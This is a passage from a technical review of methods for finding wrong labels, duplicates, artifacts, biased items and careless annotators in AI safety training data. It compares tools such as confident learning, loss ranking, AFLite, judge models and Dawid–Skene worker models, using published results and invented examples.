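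Twins affect the matrix more than the scores. Docta estimates the matrix from each item's two nearest neighbours, so one twin is half the evidence. If the score used ten neighbours, the twin would have only one vote in ten. Templates could damage the scores more. If a worker sends 20 versions of one attack and the assistant refuses only two, most of the neighbours of those two would be harmful conversations, so the filter could flag the refusals' correct "harmless" labels.

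The problem does not always arise, because an embedding can also capture the difference between helping and refusing. In BeaverTails, one reply says that the user cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books, and Docta correctly changed its label from unsafe to safe. A developer could test the assumption by counting how often close neighbours have the same true label in a few hundred carefully checked items. Excluding neighbours with the same prompt would remove the twins but not the templates.

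Zhu and colleagues also treated each pair as one item, joining the two conversations, with the label showing which was more harmful. Docta then flagged only 5.4% of the pairs. Several of the published examples are near-ties, including one in which both replies tell the user not to steal money. This format has its own weakness, because swapping the two conversations reverses the label but may hardly change the embedding.

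### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's prediction instead of with the neighbours' labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in *Confident Learning*, and the program Cleanlab implements it. The method needs each item's label and a predicted probability for every class, from a classifier that did not train on that item. To get these probabilities, the researchers split the data into four parts, trained on three and predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every item had a prediction.

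Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that class on items with that label. A simpler rule would flag every label that differs from the most probable class, but this works badly if the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, as it often is when one class is rare.

Suppose the average, which serves as the threshold, is 0.9 for "safe" and 0.4 for "harmful", because harmful items are rare and varied. If the classifier gives an item labeled "safe" a probability of 0.55 for "safe" and 0.45 for "harmful", the method flags the label, because only the probability for "harmful" is above its threshold. If an item labeled "harmful" gets a probability of 0.85 for "safe", the method does not flag it, because 0.85 is below 0.9. The simple rule would give the opposite result in both cases. If an item passes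 both thresholds, the method uses the class with the higher probability.

The method counts the items that pass the thresholds in a table of given labels against probable true ones. Northcutt and colleagues call this table the confident joint. Some items pass neither threshold, so the method scales up the counts to match the number of items with each label. In the example of 1,000 items, suppose 360 of the 550 items labeled "safe" count as confidently safe and 80 as confidently harmful. The estimated number of errors among the "safe" labels is then 80/440 × 550 = 100. By default the filter flags only the 80, but one variant flags the 100 items labeled "safe" with the lowest predicted probability of being safe.

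Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others. The classifier's probabilities can be inaccurate within limits. A stricter condition is that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the true class, not on the text. The researchers justify this condition by noting that people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. Safety data violates it, because workers are much more likely to miss a threat phrased as a joke than a direct one, though both are in the class "harmful". Even for photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors that confident learning found and those that people recognised.

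### Loss on each label

As with preference pairs, a classifier's loss on an item is −log p, where p is now the probability the classifier gives to the item's label. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tune a pretrained model on the task and rank items outside its training data by this loss. The developer decides how far down the list to read. A variant averages the probabilities from three models.

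Chong and colleagues compared this with confident learning on six datasets. For two sets of reviews, five crowdworkers judged each suspicious label. The total number of errors in the reviews is unknown, so the table gives only precision for them. The other four datasets have more reliable labels for comparison. In those, the researchers examined as many suspicious labels as there were errors, which makes precision and recall equal.

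| Dataset | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 41% | 68% | 69% |
| Amazon reviews | 51% | 64% | 66% |
| Legal documents | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| SNLI, 5% of labels replaced by a dissenting worker's | 18% | 45% | 46% |
| Words in tweets, 5% of labels replaced by a dissenting worker's | 36% | 65% | 66% |
| Words in tweets, labelled by the crowd's majority | 44% | 47% | 48% |

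Much of this advantage comes from the pretrained models. Confident learning used simpler classifiers built on word vectors. When the researchers applied it to the three pretrained models instead, it flagged nearly the same items as plain loss ranking, and its precision on SNLI was 47%. Across 13 pretrained models, lower overall task loss was closely linked to better error detection. A developer may therefore gain more from a better classifier than from a more elaborate rule for interpreting its predictions.

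A good ranking can save a lot of work. For the tweets with 5% wrong labels, re-reading the 5% of items with the highest loss would find about two thirds of the errors. Re-reading the top 10% would find 88% of them, compared with about 10% if the same number of items were chosen at random.

#### Checking the checkers

The precision figures for reviews depend on the crowdworkers who judged the flagged labels. Northcutt and colleagues had earlier used crowdworkers to check labels flagged by confident learning. Chong and colleagues found that this procedure attracted workers who spent implausibly little time on the text, so they added four safeguards and repeated it on 1,310 film reviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews.

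| Result of the check | IMDB, old procedure | IMDB, new procedure | Amazon, old procedure | Amazon, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority agreed on a different label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
| No majority for any label | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Majority confirmed the original label | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |

Both procedures count a label as wrong unless a majority confirms it. By this standard, careless checking made the filter look more precise than it was. On IMDB, its precision was 55% with the old procedure and 41% with the new one, and on Amazon it was 73% and 51%. If a label counts as wrong only when checkers agree on a replacement, precision with the new procedure falls to 14% on IMDB and 36% on Amazon. The other unconfirmed labels may be on ambiguous reviews, and a developer has no clear way to correct those.

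### Training history

Loss at the end of training may not show how a model arrived at its prediction. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses the probability the model assigns to an item's given label after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The item's confidence is the average of these probabilities over all epochs, and its variability is their standard deviation. The table shows three invented items.

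| Item | Probability of the given label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that easy items are the most common. *Dataset Cartography* reports that hard-to-learn items often have data errors, while ambiguous ones help a model perform well. Its map of the data can therefore keep a developer from deleting every item on which the model has low confidence. But the map cannot separate a wrong label from a correct label on a kind of text the model has hardly seen, because the model can give both a low probability throughout training.

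#### Instruction data

Data for training assistants often has a written answer instead of a class label. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, adapted the use of training history to such answers and tested four scores. The simplest score worked best. It is the average probability, over all epochs, that the model gives to each word or word fragment of the answer, and a low average suggests an error.

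They tested the scores on three datasets in which some answers were known to be wrong and others right. In the first, they planted the errors themselves, for example by swapping answers or deleting half of a prompt. The errors in the other two arose naturally, and three annotators confirmed them. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall. For a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of errors in the test data.

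| Dataset | Random ranking | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts, planted errors | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-Natural Instructions, natural errors | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca, natural errors | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The scores worked much better on the planted errors than on the natural ones. The modest results for natural errors are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of 16 combinations of score and model size. No model size was best throughout, and the largest of the four never gave the best result. On Super-Natural Instructions, average probability calculated with the smallest model did worse than a random ranking.

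The natural error sets had only 585 and 146 wrong items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also left out toxicity and other safety problems, which they thought needed separate work. The experiment therefore does not show whether average probability would find harmful answers. It might miss them, because fluent dangerous instructions could easily be more predictable than a clumsy refusal.

### Disagreement with several reward models

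For preference pairs, a developer can train several reward models and measure the gap between each model's scores for the chosen and rejected replies. A negative gap means the model scored the rejected reply higher, which contradicts the label. A negative gap from every model has a different meaning from a negative gap from only some of them.

| Invented pair | Gaps from four reward models | Mean | Standard deviation | Likely explanation |
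|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1, −1.8, −2.0, −2.3 | −2.05 | 0.18 | Wrong label, or an error shared by the models |
| B | 1.5, −1.2, 0.9, −1.4 | −0.05 | 1.27 | Unfamiliar or difficult pair |
| C | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Near-tie |

Pair A is the best candidate for a corrected label. Pair B needs careful human judgement, and re-reading pair C would probably waste money. A filter that flags only disagreement between models would pick B and miss A. The models should also score pairs they were not trained on, since a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label.

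This method is hard to test directly. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) notes that preference data has no ground truth, so it judges cleaning methods by the models trained on the cleaned data. It also suggests a benchmark with partly verified labels, which would let researchers measure a filter's accuracy directly.

Chong and colleagues also tested classifiers that average three models, which they expected to help because models pick up different accidental patterns from wrong labels. Compared with a single model, the gain in precision was at most two points on five of their six datasets, and on the legal documents precision fell from 46% to 38%. The models had the same architecture and training data, and averaging cannot remove an error that all of them learned. Reward models trained on different workers' labels might be more independent, provided the workers do not share the error.

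### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can also check a label against the item and the labelling instructions. Because it does not learn from the dataset's labels, it can catch errors that most of the crowd made, which the other filters tend to miss. However, its judgments also reflect its own standard of harm.

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used this method to prepare data for a commercial safety filter in *Protect*. They collected public and private datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), and found that many of the original labels reflected keywords rather than context. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out its reasoning for each item and proposed a label, "passed" or "failed". The researchers audited samples of the changes and revised the process several times before applying it.

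The process changed 20.9% of the 48,218 labels for texts, 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed". Many false alarms in the keyword labels would explain this pattern, but so would a judge that is too lenient. The earlier comparison with human labels is a reason for caution, because GPT-4o-mini was more lenient than people in nearly all of their disagreements.

Even a low error rate matters when the changes are so one-sided. If more than 3.5% of the 9,738 changes to "passed" were wrong, the relabelling would have added more missed violations than the 341 it removed. Avinash and colleagues do not report precision or recall for the relabelling, so it is unclear whether the error rate exceeded 3.5%. They were more careful with images, where they kept every "failed" label and allowed changes only from "passed" to "failed". That rule avoids new missed violations but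 leaves the old false alarms in place.

Using several judges reduces reliance on one model, but it can greatly change the result, as it did for HH-RLHF when three models had to agree on each error. A developer would still need a sample of careful human labels to know whether the errors this rule drops were false alarms.

### Comparing filters on planted errors

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison of these methods in *AQuA*. They planted label errors in text, images, tables and time series, at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, and tested four filters: a method that compares neighbours' labels, much as Docta does; confident learning; AUM, which tracks the gap between the model's score for the given label and its highest score for any other label during training; and CINCER, which can ask an expert about suspicious items and show a contradicting example. Overall, the neighbour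 method was best at finding the planted errors, and confident learning was consistently the worst.

The differences in the ranking are less meaningful than they appear. The main results use a weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for right labels, weighting each by how common those labels are. Since most labels are right, a filter can score well without finding any errors. A filter that flags nothing scores about 75.8% on average across the three error rates.

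| Filter | Weighted F1 on hate-speech data with random errors |
|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | 77.7% |
| AUM | 75.3% |
| CINCER | 75.2% |
| Confident learning | 58.9% |
| Flagging nothing (calculated) | 75.8% |

On this dataset, only the neighbour method scored higher than no filtering, and only by two points. Confident learning must have flagged many correct labels to score so low. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning and used smaller models than a developer would choose today, so better settings might improve the results. The comparison also shows that a useless filter can get a respectable score on a single summary measure. A developer with a fixed budget for re-reading would learn more from the precision among the first thousand flagged items.

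Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. A program that flips labels at random will often put "harmful" on a recipe, an error any reasonable classifier can detect. People make mistakes on texts that are easy to misjudge. Chong and colleagues found that randomly flipped labels had distinctly high losses, whereas the losses on human errors overlapped much more with those on correct labels.

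### Unusual labels and shared errors

Filters based on neighbours, predictions or loss all look for labels that differ from what the rest of the dataset suggests. This works if errors are scattered, because most of the labels around a wrong one are correct, but it fails if most workers make the same mistake.

Suppose a dataset has 100 requests for a drug under a new slang name, and workers who do not recognise the name label 70 of them "safe". The neighbours of each request are then mostly labelled "safe", and a classifier learns to treat the name as harmless. The filter accepts the 70 wrong labels and flags the 30 correct ones. If the developer flips the flagged labels automatically, all 100 will be wrong.

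Chong and colleagues' two versions of the tweet data come close to a direct test. In one, 5% of the labels came from individual workers who disagreed with the experts. In the other, all the labels came from the crowd's majority vote, which differed from the experts' labels for 20.5% of words. Checking as many of the highest-loss items as there were errors found 66% of the individual workers' errors, 13 times as many as checking random items would. It found 48% of the majority's errors, only 2.3 times as many as random checking would.

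The models had learned the majority's mistakes. One trained on the majority labels matched the crowd's labels on 89.3% of the test words but the experts' labels on only 82.0%. A model trained on labels with individual workers' errors also matched 89.3% of the noisy test labels, but it matched 92.8% of the experts' labels. Reidsma and Carletta's simulations had shown the same contrast between shared and random errors. On the majority's errors, confident learning was almost as good as loss ranking (44% against 48%), so the stronger models helped much less than they did on individual workers' errors.

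These filters can also flag correct labels on rare items. If only a few attacks in a dataset use coded language, their closest neighbours may be harmless messages, and a classifier may give "harmful" a low probability. The filter will then flag the attacks as mislabelled. Deleting them would remove some of the examples that a safety model most needs, and the number of deleted labels would not show this loss.

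Re-reading flagged items avoids this damage if the readers know more than the original workers, but it misses errors the filter didn't flag. To find those, a developer also has to re-read a random sample of unflagged items. In the Civil Comments check, 18.9% of the sampled labels that Docta had accepted were wrong.

Grouping the scores can also expose a shared error. In Super-Natural Instructions, a fault in a task often affected many of its items, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues combined the scores within each task and ranked tasks instead of items. Average precision was 48.1% for ranking items and 69.3% for ranking tasks, though the two figures are not directly comparable. A developer could group red-team conversations by topic or template in the same way, but a group will stand out only if its errors make the text or labels harder for the model to predict.

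## Filters that look for repetition, shortcuts, stereotypes and careless workers

If a worker submits the same attack fifty times and labels it correctly each time, a filter that removes only wrongly labeled examples will keep all fifty copies. Finding repetition, artifacts, stereotypes and careless workers requires other filters.

### Repeated items

The simplest filter deletes exact copies. *SoK* (2026) combined 868,374 records of prompt-injection attacks from existing datasets and deleted the 48.8% that matched an earlier record byte for byte. It compared templates for attacks that had a known one and the text for the rest. The researchers then searched the remaining records for reusable templates and ended up with 63,529 distinct ones. Programs and competitions produced many of these attacks, so the figures may not apply to attacks written by crowdworkers.

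Exact matching misses a copy that differs by a single letter. Near-duplicate filters allow for small changes, for example by measuring word overlap. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two items share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The table compares three invented requests with "Tell me a cruel nickname for a plumber that starts with B".

| Request | Word overlap | Likely embedding similarity |
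|---|---|---|
| Tell me a cruel nickname for a dentist that starts with G | 9/13 = 0.69 | High |
| What mean name beginning with D could I call my accountant? | 1/21 = 0.05 | Fairly high |
| Tell me a kind nickname for a plumber that starts with B | 10/12 = 0.83 | High |

A filter that removes items with an overlap above 0.6 would catch the dentist item but miss the accountant one. It would also remove the request for a kind nickname as a copy, even though that request is harmless and would teach a model where the boundary lies. Embeddings can catch the accountant item because they depend more on meaning than on exact words, but they may not separate "kind" from "cruel" either. Replacing every job and letter with a placeholder would reduce all the items made from the template to one, but only if someone has noticed the template.

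Filters based on embedding similarity can mistake prompts that differ in harm for duplicates. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found seven pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 among prompts that people had rated for harm. They judged only three pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a filter set at 0.7 would have deleted useful contrasts. No pair reached 0.8, so a filter set at 0.8 would have found nothing.

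Some safety datasets are very repetitive, even by a strict standard. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of the 520 items in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, are near-identical at a similarity of 0.95. Repetition was much less common in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

Some templated prompts are written deliberately, not by workers in a hurry. *ALERT* (2024), a safety benchmark, started from Anthropic's red-team attacks, but some categories of risk had too few prompts. It used templates to add more, such as requests for help evading taxes in one US state after another. A near-duplicate filter would remove many of these additions. The developer could instead keep them but give each group of near-duplicates the weight of a single item in training.

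A cap on items per worker is easier to apply but does not detect repetition. In Anthropic's data, about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. If all 50 exceeded a cap of 200 attacks and nobody else did, the cap would discard more than half of the data, including original attacks, and the same 50 people would still account for 56% of the roughly 17,800 attacks left. A worker who used one template half the time would probably still have about 100 copies in the dataset, so it makes sense to remove near-duplicates before applying the cap.

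### Removing the easiest items

Near-duplicate filters ignore labels, so they miss an artifact that appears in otherwise different sentences. AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, removes items whose labels are easy to guess. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI), set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other item into an embedding.
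2. Split these items at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
5. Start again with the remaining items. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

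*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied a simpler version to questions about the order of events, with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. Suppose "The man is sleeping" receives 12 predictions and 11 are correct. Its score is 0.92, so the filter removes it. A sentence with 7 correct predictions out of 12 scores 0.58 and stays.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to reduce SNLI to about a sixth of its size. The table gives the accuracy of people and of RoBERTa, a pretrained model. The test items for the last row were also filtered with AFLite.

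| SNLI version | Training items | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Random sample | 92,000 | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| AFLite | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The filter removed many artifacts, since the hypothesis-only score fell by more than 23 points. The repeated rounds contributed to the result. When the researchers removed the same number of items in one round with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

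Human accuracy fell by about ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard items that are genuinely easy. It may also keep too many wrong labels, because a wrong label is usually hard to predict. The share of labels that people disagreed with rose from 11.9% to 22.2%, though some of the items may just be harder. But AFLite does not always keep wrong labels. In an experiment with artificial data, the researchers flipped labels on items that contained an artificial clue to the label, and AFLite removed most of the flipped labels.

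None of these experiments used safety data, where the easiest items include blunt requests for bomb recipes. A classifier can guess their label from one word, so AFLite would tend to remove them, but a safety model has to get them right every time.

Another objection is that AFLite tunes the data to the model that supplied the embeddings. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on SNLI items filtered with an older model's embeddings, 71.4% with BERT's and 62.6% with its own. But the items left by RoBERTa's filter were also hard for BERT, which scored 57.0% on them. The objection matters most when developers compare models on filtered items. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines a version of AFLite that filters test items separately from training items. If a filter deletes the test questions that are easy for one model, that model is at a disadvantage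 against an equally good one that makes different mistakes.

The filtered items were more useful for training than their number would suggest. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 items kept by a milder version of the filter. On the part of the HANS test set that targets word overlap, the model scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random sample of 182,000 items. It also did better than the model trained on the full data on six of nine other outside tests, although several differences were small. For photographs, filtering did more harm than good. On a set of unusual images, a model trained on the filtered 40% of the data scored 10.4%, compared with 20.6% for one trained on all of it.

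### Stereotypes and mentions of groups

A filter that uses a list of identity terms checks only whether a word is present, so it can flag sentences that contain no stereotype and miss ones that do. It would flag "My Muslim neighbour runs the quiz on Thursdays", which contains no stereotype. It would flag "Grandmothers are wonderful, but it is kinder to let someone younger work the buzzer", which does contain one, only if "grandmother" is on the list. Removing pairs from HH-RLHF with such a list also made models refuse less in general.

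A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as rude or abusive, so it could miss the sentence about grandmothers, which is polite, and flag the sentence about the neighbour, which contains a word that often appears in abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research from 2018 showing that identity terms can become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples.

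Dialect can mislead classifiers in the same way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Another 2019 study found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Part of the problem came from the annotators, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In later work by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

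In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times higher for African American English than for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher. These are ratios of scores, so the number of harmless texts a filter would remove also depends on the threshold the developer sets.

A judge model can at least assess what a sentence says about a group. *BiasAlert* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three moderation tools, several judge models and the paper's own detector on Reddit comments and sentences from CrowS-Pairs. The table gives their accuracy. The last row is an estimate from the published accuracy and F1 scores, which imply that most test items counted as biased.

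| Filter | Reddit comments | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% | 67% |
| Azure Content Safety | 61% | 63% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 62% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 61% | 43% |
| BiasAlert | 84% | 70% |
| Flagging everything | About 57% | About 75% |

On CrowS-Pairs, no filter was clearly better than flagging everything. GPT-4 flagged too little, catching only about four in ten of the biased sentences. BiasAlert did much better on the Reddit comments, but Fan and colleagues had trained it on other comments from the same dataset. It looks up similar known stereotypes in a database, and the researchers acknowledge that the lookup misses implicit ones. Giving GPT-4 this database, step-by-step instructions and worked examples raised its accuracy on the Reddit comments from 61% to 69%. The filters date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do considerably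 better.

The choice of judge also affects the result. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used five language models to judge BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

All these filters check one item at a time, so they miss stereotypes that build up across items, such as quiz stories in which the person who cannot work the buzzer is always a grandmother. To find such a pattern, a developer has to count which words occur together across the dataset, as Rudinger and colleagues did for SNLI.

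### Careless workers

A gold question has an answer the developer already knows. If a worker must get eight of ten two-choice gold questions right, someone who clicks at random passes only 5.5% of the time. But if eight of the ten answers are "safe", a worker who always clicks "safe" passes every time. Gold questions therefore need a balance of answers, and careful people would have to agree on those answers.

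The developer can also show workers an item they have already rated. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each worker's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per worker. Repeats measure consistency without requiring a correct answer, but a worker who always clicks "safe" passes too. Inel and colleagues recommend repeating the whole collection later, with similar or different raters, which shows whether the labels are stable.

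If several people label each item, the developer can estimate each worker's reliability without gold questions. The standard method is a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. It starts with a rough guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each worker labels safe items as harmful and harmful items as safe, then uses those rates to improve the guesses. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

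In an invented example, half of all items are harmful. Ana says "harmful" for 90% of harmful items and 5% of safe ones. Ben and Cy are less reliable, and each says "safe" for 70% of safe items but also for 40% of harmful ones. If Ana calls an item harmful and the other two call it safe, the chance that it is harmful is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.85.

In the model, Ana's label outweighs the majority's. This depends on the workers making independent mistakes. If Ben, Cy and most of the crowd miss the same kind of harm, the model will rate Ana as the unreliable one.

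#### Tests with known careless raters

Few public datasets include answers from people the researchers rejected. One exception is DICES, a dataset created to study disagreement about safety (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). For one part of it, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers rejected 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

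Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether three methods could find these 19 people from their ratings alone. The first scores raters by their average kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to the Dawid–Skene model and estimates how often each person gives the true answer and how often they answer without regard to the item.

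Treating every rater as genuine is correct for 104 of the 123 raters, or 85%. Kappa and MACE improved on this only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly fell below 85%. On a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom had failed quality checks, no method did better than keeping everyone. Once the methods removed more than about 5% of the raters, they also moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters.

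Most of the rejected raters had answer patterns similar to everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Such repetition is hard to detect with agreement scores, because someone who always answers "safe" will often agree with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that spammers are less random than the methods assume. For DICES, this finding partly reflects the rejection criteria, which included giving every conversation the same label.

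*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model designed to separate spam from systematic disagreement. In tests where each worker's true reliability was known, the model's estimates correlated with it at 0.81. The model was less accurate when few people from a minority had rated an item. As the share of spam rose from zero to 25%, its accuracy for minority answers fell by an average of 4.22%.

#### Pasted model output

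Worker filters also have to address workers who use a language model to do the task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) combined keystroke records with a text classifier to reach the estimate, mentioned earlier, that 33% to 46% of workers on a summarisation task had used one. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports a rate of about a third on another platform. Its classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others. The classifier had no information about copying, so the difference suggests that it was detecting model output. The 9% could be false alarms or retyped model output.

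Blocking copy and paste does not solve the problem. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a trial with 51 Mechanical Turk respondents. Keystroke data was missing from 13.7% of the responses, which suggests that some people had disabled the script. Even if blocking reduces the use of models, respondents may write poor answers of their own.

These studies concern written text. A worker who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and clicks the one it recommends leaves no pasted text to detect. If many workers consult the same chatbot, they will also share its errors, and agreement scores will not reveal them.

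### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not express a stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In *PluriHarms* (2026), where people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, one person rated two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. That dataset has three pairs of equivalent prompts, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

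The most widely applicable result comes from PluriHarms, where filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. They then compared the majority labels from groups of five annotators drawn from everyone, the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

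According to the appendix, using only the consistent half of the annotators changed the label for 17 prompts compared with using everyone, and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine the two counts. Keeping only the consistent annotators would then have changed about 11% of the labels, and even that required removing half of the annotators, far more than the 5% at which the filters on DICES began to do damage.

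The filter also made the labels stricter, because the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent annotators are too permissive. Another explanation is that the measure penalises people who make distinctions. Someone who gives a low score to a question about warning signs of self-harm and a high score to a request for methods looks less consistent than someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95. Measuring consistency on exact repeats of a prompt would avoid this problem, but PluriHarms has none. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

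### When disagreement carries information

*PluriHarms* itself draws the opposite conclusion from the same ratings. In that paper, models adapted to individuals predicted people's harm ratings more accurately than a consensus did. Knowing who gave a rating would not help if the disagreements were only noise. However, part of the gain may come from learning how each person uses the scale.

Aroyo and colleagues use DICES, whose raters came from a range of ages and ethnic groups, to argue for keeping disagreement. After removing the 19 rejected raters, they compared the majority's label for each conversation with that of a safety expert, whose label five other experts had verified. The two labels differed for 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. If the experts were right, the raters who noticed the harm in those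 30% were in the minority. A filter based on agreement would lower their scores and could remove them.

However, some of the disagreement in DICES is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had judged the whole conversation, including the user's provocation, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Clearer instructions would fix that mistake. Other raters thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without correcting a harmful remark, which is a reasonable view on a question the instructions had not settled.

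The differences between groups also seem limited. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement in DICES (0.24 on a chance-corrected scale) but only a weak link between ratings and demographics. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that opinion on most of the dataset's items does not divide into opposing camps. Majority voting in DICES therefore probably overrides individuals more often than it overrides whole groups.

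A developer can reduce the risk of removing honest dissenters by relying on signs that don't depend on a rater's opinions. These include implausible speed, the same label for every item, and conflicting answers when an item is repeated exactly. Low agreement with other raters is better used as a reason to read a sample of someone's work.

### Which filters find which defects

In the table, "missed" without a source follows from how the filter works, and "probably" means that the evidence is indirect.

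| Defect | Wrong-label filters | Near-duplicate filters | AFLite | Toxicity and identity-term filters | Judge models | Worker filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Detected: 66% found in tweets by re-reading 5% of labels (Chong and colleagues) | Missed: labels ignored | Probably made worse: human disagreement with SNLI labels rose from 12% to 22% (Le Bras and colleagues) | Untested | Detected, but unreliably: three judges agreed on 38 of 191 errors (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*) | Detected: reliability estimates had a 0.81 correlation with the truth (*NUTMEG*) |
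| Shared label errors | Mostly missed: 2.3 times as good as random checks (Chong and colleagues) | Missed: labels ignored | Untested | Made worse: African American English up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*) | Untested | Probably made worse: crowd outvoted the expert's "unsafe" in 30% of conversations (Aroyo and colleagues) |
| Invalid items | Detected: average precision 84% for planted faults, 50% at random (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) | Detected only when texts are identical | Untested | Untested | Untested | Detected in part: 16% of answers suspiciously short (Hu and Strout) |
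| Near-duplicates | Missed, and near-identical items can distort the estimates (Zhu and colleagues) | Detected: 48.8% of records were exact copies (*SoK*) | Untested | Missed: one item read at a time | Missed: one item read at a time | Untested: caps limit copies without finding them |
| Annotation artifacts | Missed: predictable labels pass | Untested | Detected: hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5% (Le Bras and colleagues) | Probably detected in part: refusals fell for most groups, with no control for data size (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Untested | Untested |
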